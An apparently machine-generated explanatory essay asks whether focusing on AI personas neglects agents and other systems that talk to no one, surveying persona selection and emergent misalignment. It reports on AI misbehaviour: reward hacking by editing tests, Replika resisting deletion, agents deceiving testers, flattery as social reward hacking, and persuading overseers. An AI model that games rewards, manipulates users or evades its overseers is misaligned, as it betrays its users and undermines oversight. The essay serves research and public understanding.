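# Does a focus on AI personas neglect the dangers of non-conversational AI?

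## Personas, agents and systems that talk to no one

An AI persona is a recognisable character, with traits, aims and a manner of speaking, that a language model presents or simulates. The best-known kind is the polite assistant that answers questions in ChatGPT or Claude. Some people who write about AI risk focus on personas, either because they worry about what chatbots do to the people who trust them or because they think a model's character is the best guide to its behaviour. Critics object that many AI systems work without talking to anyone, and that some of these may be among the most dangerous.

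Chat is only one form AI can take. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, point out that AI has long been used in specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, and FourCastNet, which predicts the weather. They argue that the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 led the public to see conversation as the normal way to use AI. By late 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together had billions of monthly users.

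### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that developers train to predict text in documents from across the web. At each point in a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually follows. The penalty is about 0.69 if that probability was one in two, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a base model.

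A base model only continues text. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, gave the same instruction to two versions of one small model. The base version continued the instruction as if it were the start of a passage, while the version with further training answered it.

Even so, a base model already has the makings of a persona. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares the model to an author and uses "personas" for the characters it learns to simulate. It gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story well, a model has to keep track of what Linda knows and what David wants.

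Developers can get a crude assistant out of a base model with no further training. They write a transcript between a user and an "Assistant", insert the user's question, and let the model predict what the Assistant says next. One early recipe placed fourteen sample conversations before the question, all with a helpful Assistant, so that a helpful reply became the most likely continuation.

Post-training, the training that follows text prediction, writes this tendency into the weights. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, sorts it into three kinds:

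- **Supervised fine-tuning** uses the same prediction task as before, on examples of instructions with good answers. InstructGPT, an early assistant model from OpenAI, learned from roughly 13,000 such examples, according to Barolo.
- **Preference tuning** starts from people who rank several answers to the same question. In its classic form a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. The language model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more probable.
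- **Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards** replaces the learned judge with a program, for instance a unit test that checks whether a piece of code works.

Reinforcement learning is training that makes behaviour more likely when it earns a reward. Preference tuning rewards answers that human readers like, so it directly affects how the model comes across, whereas a reward based on unit tests depends only on whether the code passes.

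A model can hack either kind of reward, which means earning it in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a model that should fix a bug might edit the test instead. Verma's book on failed training runs describes one in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. This pattern is a standard reason to check for reward hacking, but not proof of it.

All this usually produces a model with a default character, often called the Assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) traces that character to post-training as a whole and shows that a model can be closer to or further from it. In a conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, drifted away from the pattern that marks the Assistant.

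### How the same model becomes an agent

When asked for today's weather in Vienna, a language model without tools will either invent an answer or reply that it cannot tell. Barolo uses this case to explain tool use. Developers train the model to write a structured request instead, which names a function (look up the weather) and a parameter (Vienna). The model still produces only text. An ordinary program reads the request, runs the function and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then continues with real data.

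An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a browser or a command line, in a loop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, calls the software around the model "scaffolding". It also distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts.

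*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents. To be included, a product had to work with little oversight, break a broad goal into steps, make changes on a computer, and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. Nearly all ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, the same families behind the popular chatbots. Twelve were chat applications with tools attached, so many products are both chatbots and agents.

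However, agents can cause harm more directly than chatbots. As Staufer and colleagues note, a chatbot often does harm when a person acts on its output, for example by running malicious code it wrote. An agent can carry out the attack itself, such as by breaking into a website.

### Three properties that come apart

Arguments about personas often conflate three properties that a system may have: a persona, a conversational interface that takes in messages and returns replies, and a human audience that reads or hears what the system produces.

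Companion chatbots have all of these, which is probably why people confuse them. California's companion chatbot law, *CA SB243*, combines them in one definition: a natural-language interface, human-like features, and the ability to meet a user's social needs across many interactions. The law excludes bots used only for customer service or business operations, according to the law firm Skadden's briefing *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025). A customer-service bot can also have a name and a cheerful manner.

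Other systems have only some of these properties. ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's therapist program of the 1960s, had a conversational interface and a human audience but worked by simple pattern-matching. Its users supplied most of the character themselves, and Ghosh and colleagues stress that they did so knowing it was a program. A base model that writes about Linda and David simulates two personas without a chat interface. A weather forecasting system has a large audience but no persona.

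Four cases cover most of what the dispute is about.

| Case | Persona | Conversational interface | Human audience | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot | Yes, on display | Yes | Yes | A chatbot that keeps up a friendship over months |
| Language-model agent with no human reader | Yes, from training; its influence on the work is in dispute | Often in form only, with tool results in place of a person's messages | No, unless someone reads the logs | An agent that probes a network for security holes overnight |
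| Language model as a component | Trained in, seldom visible | No; text goes in and a label or score comes out | Rarely; another program reads the output | A filter that blocks harmful messages |
| Optimiser without language | No | No | Not required | A network that learned Go by reinforcement learning alone |

An optimiser without language searches for actions or designs that score well on a numerical objective. Marks and colleagues cite networks that started from random weights and reached superhuman play at chess, shogi and Go through reinforcement learning, with no human games to copy. Such a network pursues a goal very effectively but has no human characters to draw on. AlphaFold and FourCastNet do not quite belong in this row, since they predict rather than search. They are still non-conversational systems, a wider term for any AI system whose consequential work happens without talking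 with a person. The term also covers the agent and the component, both of which contain a language model.

### One model in three jobs

Suppose a developer takes one post-trained model and uses it first as a companion. The developer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages, to give the character a name and a manner. The surrounding software stores notes from earlier chats and feeds them back to the model, so the character seems to remember. The person and the model exchange messages, and any harm comes through what the person comes to believe, feel or do.

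Now the developer gives the same weights a new prompt that states a task and lists some tools. The model writes a plan, requests a command, receives the command's output as its next input and continues, perhaps for hours, and nobody has to read any of the text. The model affects the outside world through its commands.

When a model serves as a component, the developer asks it only for a judgement. The prompts in *The Alignment Waltz* (2025), a paper on training models to work together for safety, show how much these instructions differ from an assistant's. One prompt sets up a helpful assistant that answers a user's questions. The other instructs the model to assess that conversation and give feedback that would make the reply safe without making it needlessly unhelpful. The assistant model receives this feedback and is told never to mention it to the user. Many components write only a label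 or a score. Staufer and colleagues used GPT-5.2 in a similar supporting role, to check their own notes on the 30 agents for mistakes.

Across the three jobs, the developer has changed the instructions, the source of the input, the reader and how much the output can affect, but the weights are the same, including whatever post-training put into them. The effects of post-training can matter even when the model outputs a single word. Barolo warns that value biases from post-training can enter research data when scholars use models to label it.

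The Assistant character sometimes seems to depend on the dialogue format. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it didn't write a poem but continued the text as though it were part of a programming notebook file, much as a base model might. But Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, found that the assistant's preference for harmless tasks over harmful ones also shapes what a model predicts the user will say. The preference was small or close to zero in base models and appeared with post-training in several families of open models. So at least one trait affects text outside the assistant's own turns, although predicting a user's words is very different from running commands on a server.

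### Two accounts and an objection

Proponents of the relationship account believe the main danger of AI is what personas do to the people who trust, obey or become attached to them. They treat systems that don't talk to people as a lesser or different problem.

On the character account, a model's behaviour, and so its danger, is best understood and shaped through the character it plays. The most developed version of this account is the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, the hypothesis that post-training selects and refines one of the characters a model learned to simulate from text.

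Critics of both object that cyber agents, automated researchers and optimisers in infrastructure can do serious harm without talking to anyone. They say a focus on personas leaves these systems out of the theory and gives them too little attention.

The objection means something different in each row of the table. For companion chatbots, it can only be a complaint about priorities, because a critic can accept every harm listed and still think other systems deserve the effort more. Ghosh and colleagues, who worry about lost skills and outsourced intimacy, instead recommend task-specific tools as part of the remedy for too much chat.

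The objection is strong against the relationship account when no one reads the agent's output, since there may be nobody to form an attachment. It is weaker against the character account, because the agent runs on a model with a trained character. The critic has to show that this character no longer shapes what the agent does once the work consists of commands and test results. That is an empirical question about transfer, or whether behaviour in one setting carries over to another.

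The main worry with a component is that it will make errors. A filter that lets dangerous instructions through does harm without winning anyone over and, as far as anyone can tell, without pursuing an aim of its own. A proponent of the character account could still argue that post-training skews the filter's judgements, but would need to show that reasoning about a character predicts the filter's mistakes better than testing does.

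The critic is right by definition that studying personas does not cover an optimiser without language, because such a system has no character to study. Marks and colleagues accept this about the game-playing networks. They also find it plausible that language models would become less persona-like if developers trained them to read industrial sensors or to run hundreds of factories directly. The open questions are how much danger optimisers without language pose and whether anyone who writes about personas ever claimed to cover them.

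## The case that the danger lies in people's relationships with AI

### Dennett and the forgery of people

The philosopher Daniel Dennett put the relationship account starkly in a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*. He argued that making an AI system pass for a human is a kind of forgery, and he called such systems "counterfeit people". He ranked them as the most dangerous artefacts in human history, in passages collected in *Dennett on AI*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

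Dennett argued partly by analogy with forged money, which harms more than the person left holding it because people begin to doubt real money too. He expected counterfeit people to damage trust between humans in the same way. The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions reconstructs the analogy in steps: forgery deserves severe punishment because it undermines social trust, counterfeit people resemble forged money in the important respects, and so making them deserves severe punishment too.

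Dennett had long used the term "intentional stance" for explaining and predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, quotes his view that people take this stance towards anything that seems to talk sensibly, and that the inclination is "almost impossible to resist, even for experts".

Dennett thought that democracy depends on informed consent, and that counterfeit people would play on voters' fears to win support for policies that left those voters open to more manipulation. Other people would stop paying attention. He added that these systems, unlike nuclear bombs, can reproduce, so their makers could lose control of them. He wanted laws against making or passing on counterfeit people, a digital watermark modelled on the pattern that protects most banknotes, and strict liability for developers.

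Schliesser, who commented on a draft of the essay, accepts much of its psychology but doubts its politics. He says that forgery mainly hurt rulers who needed control of the currency to collect taxes, and that societies later abolished the death penalty for it without collapsing. He also doubts that democracy has ever depended on well-informed voters, since parties, the press and interest groups make up for much of what voters don't know. And he worries that fear of fakes could lead to a surveillance society. These are good reasons to doubt that counterfeit people would destroy civilisation, but they do much less to show that people could resist treating a fluent machine as a person.

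### Suleyman and the appearance of consciousness

Labels and watermarks help only when people mistake a machine for a human. In *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming*, Suleyman (2025) worries about people who know they are talking to an AI and still come to believe that it is conscious. Suleyman makes AI companions himself, through his work on the Copilot assistant at Microsoft AI.

He uses "seemingly conscious AI" to mean a system that shows all the outward signs of consciousness but isn't conscious. To build one, he says, a developer would need fluent language and an empathetic personality, which already exist. A long memory would keep the system's statements about itself consistent, so its claims to have experiences and a self would be believable. The system would also need apparent motives, the ability to set goals and the freedom to use tools. In August 2025 he thought developers could do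 all this within two or three years, mostly by prompting existing models.

Suleyman expects some users to conclude that such a system can suffer, and to campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. Others would struggle to refute them because nobody can observe consciousness from outside. He predicts a bitter new political division, along with more delusion and dependence among users. He therefore wants companies to build AI that always presents itself as AI, never claims to feel shame or jealousy, and occasionally breaks the illusion that it is conscious.

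He calls the question of whether AI really is conscious a distraction for now, which is the most contestable part of his case. Some academics argue that AI deserves moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance it is conscious. If they were right about some future system, training it to deny having feelings would hide the problem. Commercial pressure also works against his remedy, since, as he acknowledges, memory, planning and tool use make an assistant useful.

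Suleyman insists that seemingly conscious AI will not arise by accident. He also dismisses the fear, shared by many critics of persona-focused framings, that deception or runaway self-improvement could emerge in a system without anyone designing for it.

### Kirk and colleagues on preferences that change

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) connects these worries to the technical problem of making AI do what people want. In standard approaches, developers specify human goals for the system to learn, and people then judge whether the system meets them. Both steps work best if the person's goals are stable and exist independently of the system.

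A long relationship with an AI may change both what a person wants and how they judge what they get. For example, a lonely man might start using a companion chatbot to get better at making friends. Six months later, he might prefer the chatbot's company, no longer want to meet anyone, and give every conversation top marks. He would be completely satisfied with the chatbot, even though it had failed by the standard he set at the start.

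Kirk and colleagues use the term "socioaffective alignment" for aligning AI with human goals while taking this mutual influence into account. They fear "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues to shape a person's preferences or perceptions so that it earns short-term rewards, such as longer chats or better ratings, at the expense of the person's well-being. Flattery is the clearest example, because training a model to win users' approval can teach it to agree with them. Kirk and colleagues think social reward hacking may be most worrying when no one intends it.

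Developers of AI companions face hard questions. Should a companion give its user what he wants now, or challenge him for his long-term benefit? How can his choices remain his own when the relationship keeps reshaping his preferences? How much is good AI companionship worth if it weakens his ties to other people? Friends and teachers also change people's preferences, often for the better, so a ban on all influence would make no sense. Kirk and colleagues concede that it remains hard to tell legitimate change from undue influence.

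### From a friendly greeting to a changed decision

All these arguments rely on roughly the same chain of events, which begins with human-like cues such as greetings, jokes and fluent conversation. Kirk and colleagues draw on decades of research that finds people respond socially to a machine only if it gives such cues and seems like the source of its messages, not a channel for someone else's. British people spend almost five hours a day on their phones, but a phone seems like a channel. Recommendation algorithms use a great deal of information about their users, but few people feel close to one.

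Next, the person treats the machine as having a mind. People can do this even when they know it is a machine. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months, yet after a few exchanges with the program she asked him to leave the room.

Attachment takes longer to form. People in close relationships usually affect each other, share a history and cannot easily be replaced. A chatbot that remembers past conversations and adapts to its user can seem to offer all of this, whether or not it feels anything.

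Finally, the attachment affects what the person does. He may come to depend on the chatbot, tell it things he would tell few others, or act on its advice. Human fraudsters already exploit attachment in this way, and British police put recent losses to romance fraud at £94.7 million. People also take advice more readily from those they feel close to, and Kirk and colleagues suspect that they do the same with AI.

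The early links in this chain are much better supported than the later ones. Kirk and colleagues point out that most experiments on how people respond to computers last a single session, which can't show how a relationship develops. The chain also doesn't always end badly. Some users say that an AI companion has eased their loneliness or even helped them through suicidal thoughts.

### How many people are affected

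The largest numbers come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of active users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that with 800 million weekly users, these percentages represented 1.2 million, 1.2 million and 560,000 people respectively. The groups overlap, so adding them would overstate the total. By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

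The estimates are rough, because any method that catches most of a set of rare cases will also raise false alarms. If, hypothetically, 700 of a million users were psychotic or manic, a detector that caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other users would flag 630 real cases and about 1,000 false ones.

More importantly, the figures count distressed people who use ChatGPT, and many of them would have been distressed anyway. Platformer notes that nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year. The figures show that many ChatGPT users are in the kind of distress that concerns proponents of the relationship account, but not that the chatbot caused it.

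OpenAI also had clinicians compare replies from different models in difficult conversations about emotional reliance. A newly updated GPT-5 gave 42% fewer undesirable answers than the older GPT-4o. So developers can change how a persona treats someone who is attached to it. But the comparison did not measure how users fared afterwards, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

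Researchers at OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use it daily, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have made them worse, or people who were already struggling may have turned to ChatGPT more. The second explanation is a serious possibility, since Kirk and colleagues cite research in which loneliness often came before strong attachment. Voice mode made no difference, which suggests that more human-like cues don't always lead to more harm.

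### What the lawsuits can establish

Court cases come closest to tracing how a relationship with AI leads to harm in one person's life. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company that hosts role-playing chatbots, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that his relationship with a chatbot drew him away from his family, and that the company did not respond adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm. In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle her case and four others (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The companies did not admit liability in Garcia's case, according to The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate*.

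OpenAI faces a growing number of similar claims. By February 2026 a court had coordinated several of them into a single proceeding in California, and the company asked the public to reserve judgment until the facts emerged. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Dupré (2026) explains in *Meta’s Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits* that the plaintiffs in these cases largely share the argument that the companies chose to make their chatbots human-like and released them before they were safe.

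No court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury as of 25 October 2026, according to Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a survey of court records published by an app company. Chat logs can show what a person and a chatbot wrote to each other, and in what order, but not what would have happened with a safer chatbot or with none, and a settlement leaves that question unanswered.

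In March 2026 a California jury found that Instagram and YouTube had harmed a young woman's mental health and awarded her $6 million. Her lawyers had blamed design features such as infinite scroll. Both companies said they would appeal. The verdict may help people who sue chatbot makers, but it also complicates the argument that the danger lies in people's relationships with AI. An endless feed has no persona, so if it can create dependence, some of the harm that people attribute to a chatbot's character may come from ordinary habit-forming design.

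### AI against expert persuaders

The best controlled evidence that AI can change people's minds comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, first released in June 2026. They ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. Each then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI that argued for the position. Nobody told participants which it was. They then rated their agreement again, and the researchers compared the change with that in a control group who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major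 international competition, four of them world champions. The best performers could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift beyond control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
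| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes from the second experiment alone, and the others come from an analysis pooling the first three. Of the participants who opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

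Hackenburg and colleagues also limited the AI to roughly human message length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under these limits, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and it made only about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

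This finding fits poorly with the idea that AI gains influence by seeming human. Participants found the slower AI more human-like than the fast one, yet it persuaded them less. They also enjoyed it less and felt less understood by it, so warmth may have played some part. But the largest drops were in their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned. The fast AI seems to have been more persuasive mainly because it supplied more material. It still influenced participants through conversation, and they were poor at noticing false claims, but they did not need to be attached to it to be persuaded.

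The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per participant over the control group, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

Most of the AI's effect on attitudes faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. They could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders, and they detected no effect on a new decision to donate. Participants had also talked to strangers by text in a paid study, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom people already know and trust. It is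 also unknown whether repeated conversations, like those people have with an AI companion, would make the effects last.

### Power that people hand over

The argument that people's relationships with AI could lead to catastrophe depends on the claim that an AI gains power largely because people grant it. On this view, even a very capable system starts with little power. People control the money, passwords, laws and off switches, so the system has to get any further power from them, and a persona is an effective way to get their agreement.

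Dennett feared that counterfeit people would lead the public into "acquiescing to our own subjugation". Suleyman imagines citizens demanding legal protection for systems that claim a right not to be switched off. Kirk and colleagues observe that users have grieved when companion services shut down, and that Replika, a companion chatbot, has tried to talk users out of deleting the app. Such attachment could make a harmful system hard to withdraw. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI with bad aims could persuade the people whose job is to check it. This would be dangerous even if the persuasion later faded, because an official needs to be convinced only once to approve a system or give it access.

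Of these writers, only Dennett clearly puts this danger above the others. Suleyman wants it considered alongside the risks of superintelligence, and Kirk and colleagues describe their work as a complement to technical research on alignment.

The claim about power has not been tested at the scale that matters. Obtaining donations of a few pence is very different from controlling a bank or a power grid. Agents have deceived people during safety tests, but that does not prove they needed to. If the claim is right, dangerous systems should usually depend on somebody's trust, consent or mistake about what they are. It would seriously weaken the claim if systems could obtain money, computers and access by technical means alone, without persuading anyone.

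## The case that a model's character explains its behaviour in every setting

Proponents of the character account deny that they neglect systems that talk to no one. They argue that chatbots and agents run on the same models, so studying a model's character also means studying its agents.

The reply holds only if a model has something like a character that shapes what it does, and if that character still matters outside chat. There is much more evidence for the first claim.

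### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues set out the persona selection model in February 2026 and credit the idea to writers going back to 2022. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a plain-language summary, says that a user is talking to a character in a story that the AI generates, more than to the AI itself. The full version has four steps.

1. Learning to predict text teaches a model a wide range of characters. It also leaves many possibilities open about who "the Assistant" in a transcript might be, such as someone helpful, rude or manipulative.
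2. Post-training works like evidence about the Assistant. Each training example pairs an input x with an output y. It strengthens the possibilities on which the Assistant would answer x with y, and weakens the rest.
3. The result is still a range of characters, so chance and the conversation so far affect which one appears.
4. The Assistant's traits largely determine how the finished system behaves. To predict its behaviour, one should ask what the Assistant would do.

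The second step gives a rule for predicting generalisation, meaning how a model will behave in situations its training did not cover. For any training example, Marks and colleagues ask, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" They expect training on the example to make the Assistant more like that character, including in ways unrelated to x or y.

This is an informal use of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. If c is a possible character, then

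P(c | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, c) × P(c)

A character becomes more probable the better it predicts the model's output, and the more probable it was to begin with. Suppose a model initially assigns 79% probability to the Assistant being a competent programmer, 20% to a careless one and 1% to a malicious one. Suppose also that the competent programmer would leave a certain kind of security hole in 0.1% of programs, the careless one in 10% and the malicious one in 50%. After one flawed program, the careless programmer is the most probable, at 78%, and the probability of the malicious one has risen to 19%. After three flawed programs, it reaches 86%.

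Under the persona selection model, post-training can still teach a model new things. No character in the training text knew the exact format that Anthropic's models use to call tools. Marks and colleagues argue that the model learns this format as something the Assistant knows, much as a novelist can give a character a new skill. They can therefore treat an agent as the same character with added abilities. But this also makes their hypothesis harder to refute, because one can attribute almost any new ability to the Assistant after the fact. The hypothesis is therefore useful only if it predicts what a model will be inclined to do.

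### Insecure code and general hostility

The best-known evidence is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly on one narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained a model on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for programming help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw. The trained model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about other subjects (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). It gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48.

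Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same flawed code presented as material for a security course, and this model showed little of the broad hostility. So the flaws alone did not cause the hostility, and the apparent intention behind them seems to have mattered.

The persona selection model accounts for both results. Someone who slips a security hole into a stranger's program for no reason is probably malicious, out to sabotage people, or at least sarcastic, while someone who does it for a class is probably a teacher. Marks and colleagues give two stranger examples, also from Betley and colleagues. A model trained to use archaic names for birds later gave the number of US states as 38, as if it were still the 19th century. Another model, trained to talk like the good Terminator of the second film, behaved like the murderous one from the first film when told that the year was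 1984.

The rates of bad answers show that the Bayesian account is only approximate. In the hypothetical example above, 6,000 flawed programs would leave almost no doubt that the Assistant was malicious, but the real model still gave acceptable answers most of the time. A malicious character might behave well on most questions, but Marks and colleagues call the strict view that fine-tuning is Bayesian updating somewhat too strong for the evidence.

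A commenter on their post made a more basic objection, that proponents could have told an equally good story if the experiment had come out the other way. Most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who don't know any better, so if the model had stayed friendly, proponents could have said that it had inferred an incompetent character. The commenter wanted predictions made in advance. A co-author replied that the flaws in the training data were too blatant to look like honest mistakes, and that nobody could have told a similar story about the birds. The reply is convincing about the birds. For the code, much depends on how malicious the examples look, and people can easily judge that differently once they know the result.

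### What researchers find inside the model

Evidence from a model's internal activity is less open to this complaint. Researchers can identify patterns of activity, called features, that are associated with particular concepts, then strengthen or weaken them to see what changes. Marks and colleagues describe work by Wang and colleagues, who found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that became more active after harmful fine-tuning. Strengthening it made the model's answers worse, and weakening it made them better. The feature was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents, as one would expect if fine-tuning had selected an existing type of character.

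Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. By strengthening a single feature, they made a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and they could also bring a misaligned model almost back to normal. However, training text with a relevant meaning was not enough to produce emergent misalignment. The structure of the responses, or phrasing typical of AI-written text, was also important. This fits a little awkwardly with the persona selection model, under which what the text implies about its author should matter most.

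Nadaf isolated such a pattern before any harmful training. Nadaf ran the same responses through one open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, twice, first with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and then with one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Since the responses were identical, any difference in the model's activity reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Much of this difference was shared across four unrelated subjects, including code. Fine-tuning normally made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned, but none were misaligned when Nadaf blocked the shared pattern throughout training. Blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the shared pattern to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

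These numbers are striking, but they come from a single model and a single independent author. Blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have interfered with learning in general and not just with the spread of that behaviour. The contrast between insecure and educational code, which is the best reason to think that intentions matter, also did not appear in this model's answers. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

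Some later work suggests that harmful training does more than select a character. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), models filled in questionnaires while playing various roles. After fine-tuning on harmful data, they chose extreme ratings more often and gave less consistent answers when asked the same question again in the same role. In one large model, Qwen3-235B, the internal differences between characters also became simpler. The models seemed to have lost some of their ability to play different characters, as well as switching to a harmful one. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) adds that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether that character will explain all of the trained model's behaviour.

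How far a behaviour spreads also depends on more than the content of the examples. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compared how often models showed a trained persona in the area where they had learned it with how often they showed it elsewhere. They found a relationship of roughly this form:

Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) ≈ a + b × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained area)

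Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, and a and b are constants. Qwen and Llama models of different sizes fell near the same line. Shorter or gentler training mostly moved a model down the line, so it learned less of the behaviour and showed less of it elsewhere. But training only the later layers of a model on unsafe behaviour made the line less steep. The model still learned the behaviour well in the trained area and showed less of it elsewhere.

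That result supports the idea that character spreads in a regular way. It also shows that the rule about "what sort of character" is incomplete, because it depends only on x and y, and the researchers changed the spread by changing which parts of the network they trained. Zhao and Wu (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, reach a compatible view from 120 fine-tuned models, proposing that a model has a shared default persona, which affects its behaviour everywhere, and local personas tied to particular contexts. Behaviour that changes only a local persona tends to stay in that persona's context. How narrowly a behaviour generalised correlated with how similar the persona in the training context was to the default one (r = 0.72 in one small model).

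Whether local personas exist matters a great deal to the dispute about neglect. A developer who trains a model to be honest in chat may have changed the character shared across settings, or only the one that appears in chat.

### Inoculation prompting

If training examples work as evidence about the Assistant, developers should be able to change what a model learns from an example by changing its context. In an analogy from Marks and colleagues, a child whose parents praise him for bullying learns to be a bully, but a child praised for playing a bully in the school play does not, even though the two behave similarly on the surface.

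Inoculation prompting applies this idea to AI. Before fine-tuning, the developer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, then leaves it out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4.1 on three sets of examples that normally cause emergent misalignment. One contained insecure code, another contained reward hacking, and the third contained only odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" worked on all three. Models trained with it gave far fewer hostile answers than models trained without it, although they still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

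The content of the instruction mattered. An instruction saying that the model's code often contains subtle errors also worked, but a very similar one that mentioned code but not errors did not. This fits the view that the instruction explains away what would otherwise look like malice.

But Tan and colleagues explain inoculation prompting without appealing to characters. They trained a model on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the examples, the model learned to use capitals but went on answering in English. The instruction makes the Spanish answers easier to predict, which lowers the training penalty, so training does less to make the model speak Spanish everywhere. The same could be true of an instruction to be evil. In that case inoculation prompting would work for characters because it works for any trait, and its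 success would be only weak evidence for the persona selection model.

The odd tastes are hard for everyone to explain. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model somehow perceives ill intent in them, but a person who enjoys bad recorder music isn't obviously dangerous. If that taste counts as a sign of malice, then probably anything could.

Inoculation can also leave the problem partly in place. Tan and colleagues found that an inoculated model became broadly misaligned again when they told it "You write insecure code", even though this instruction had not appeared in training and asked for no other bad behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), as its full title indicates, is about common remedies that hide emergent misalignment behind triggers in the context. This should worry anyone who relies on tests of character in ordinary chat, because a coding agent works with instructions and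 files about code, and some of them could act as triggers.

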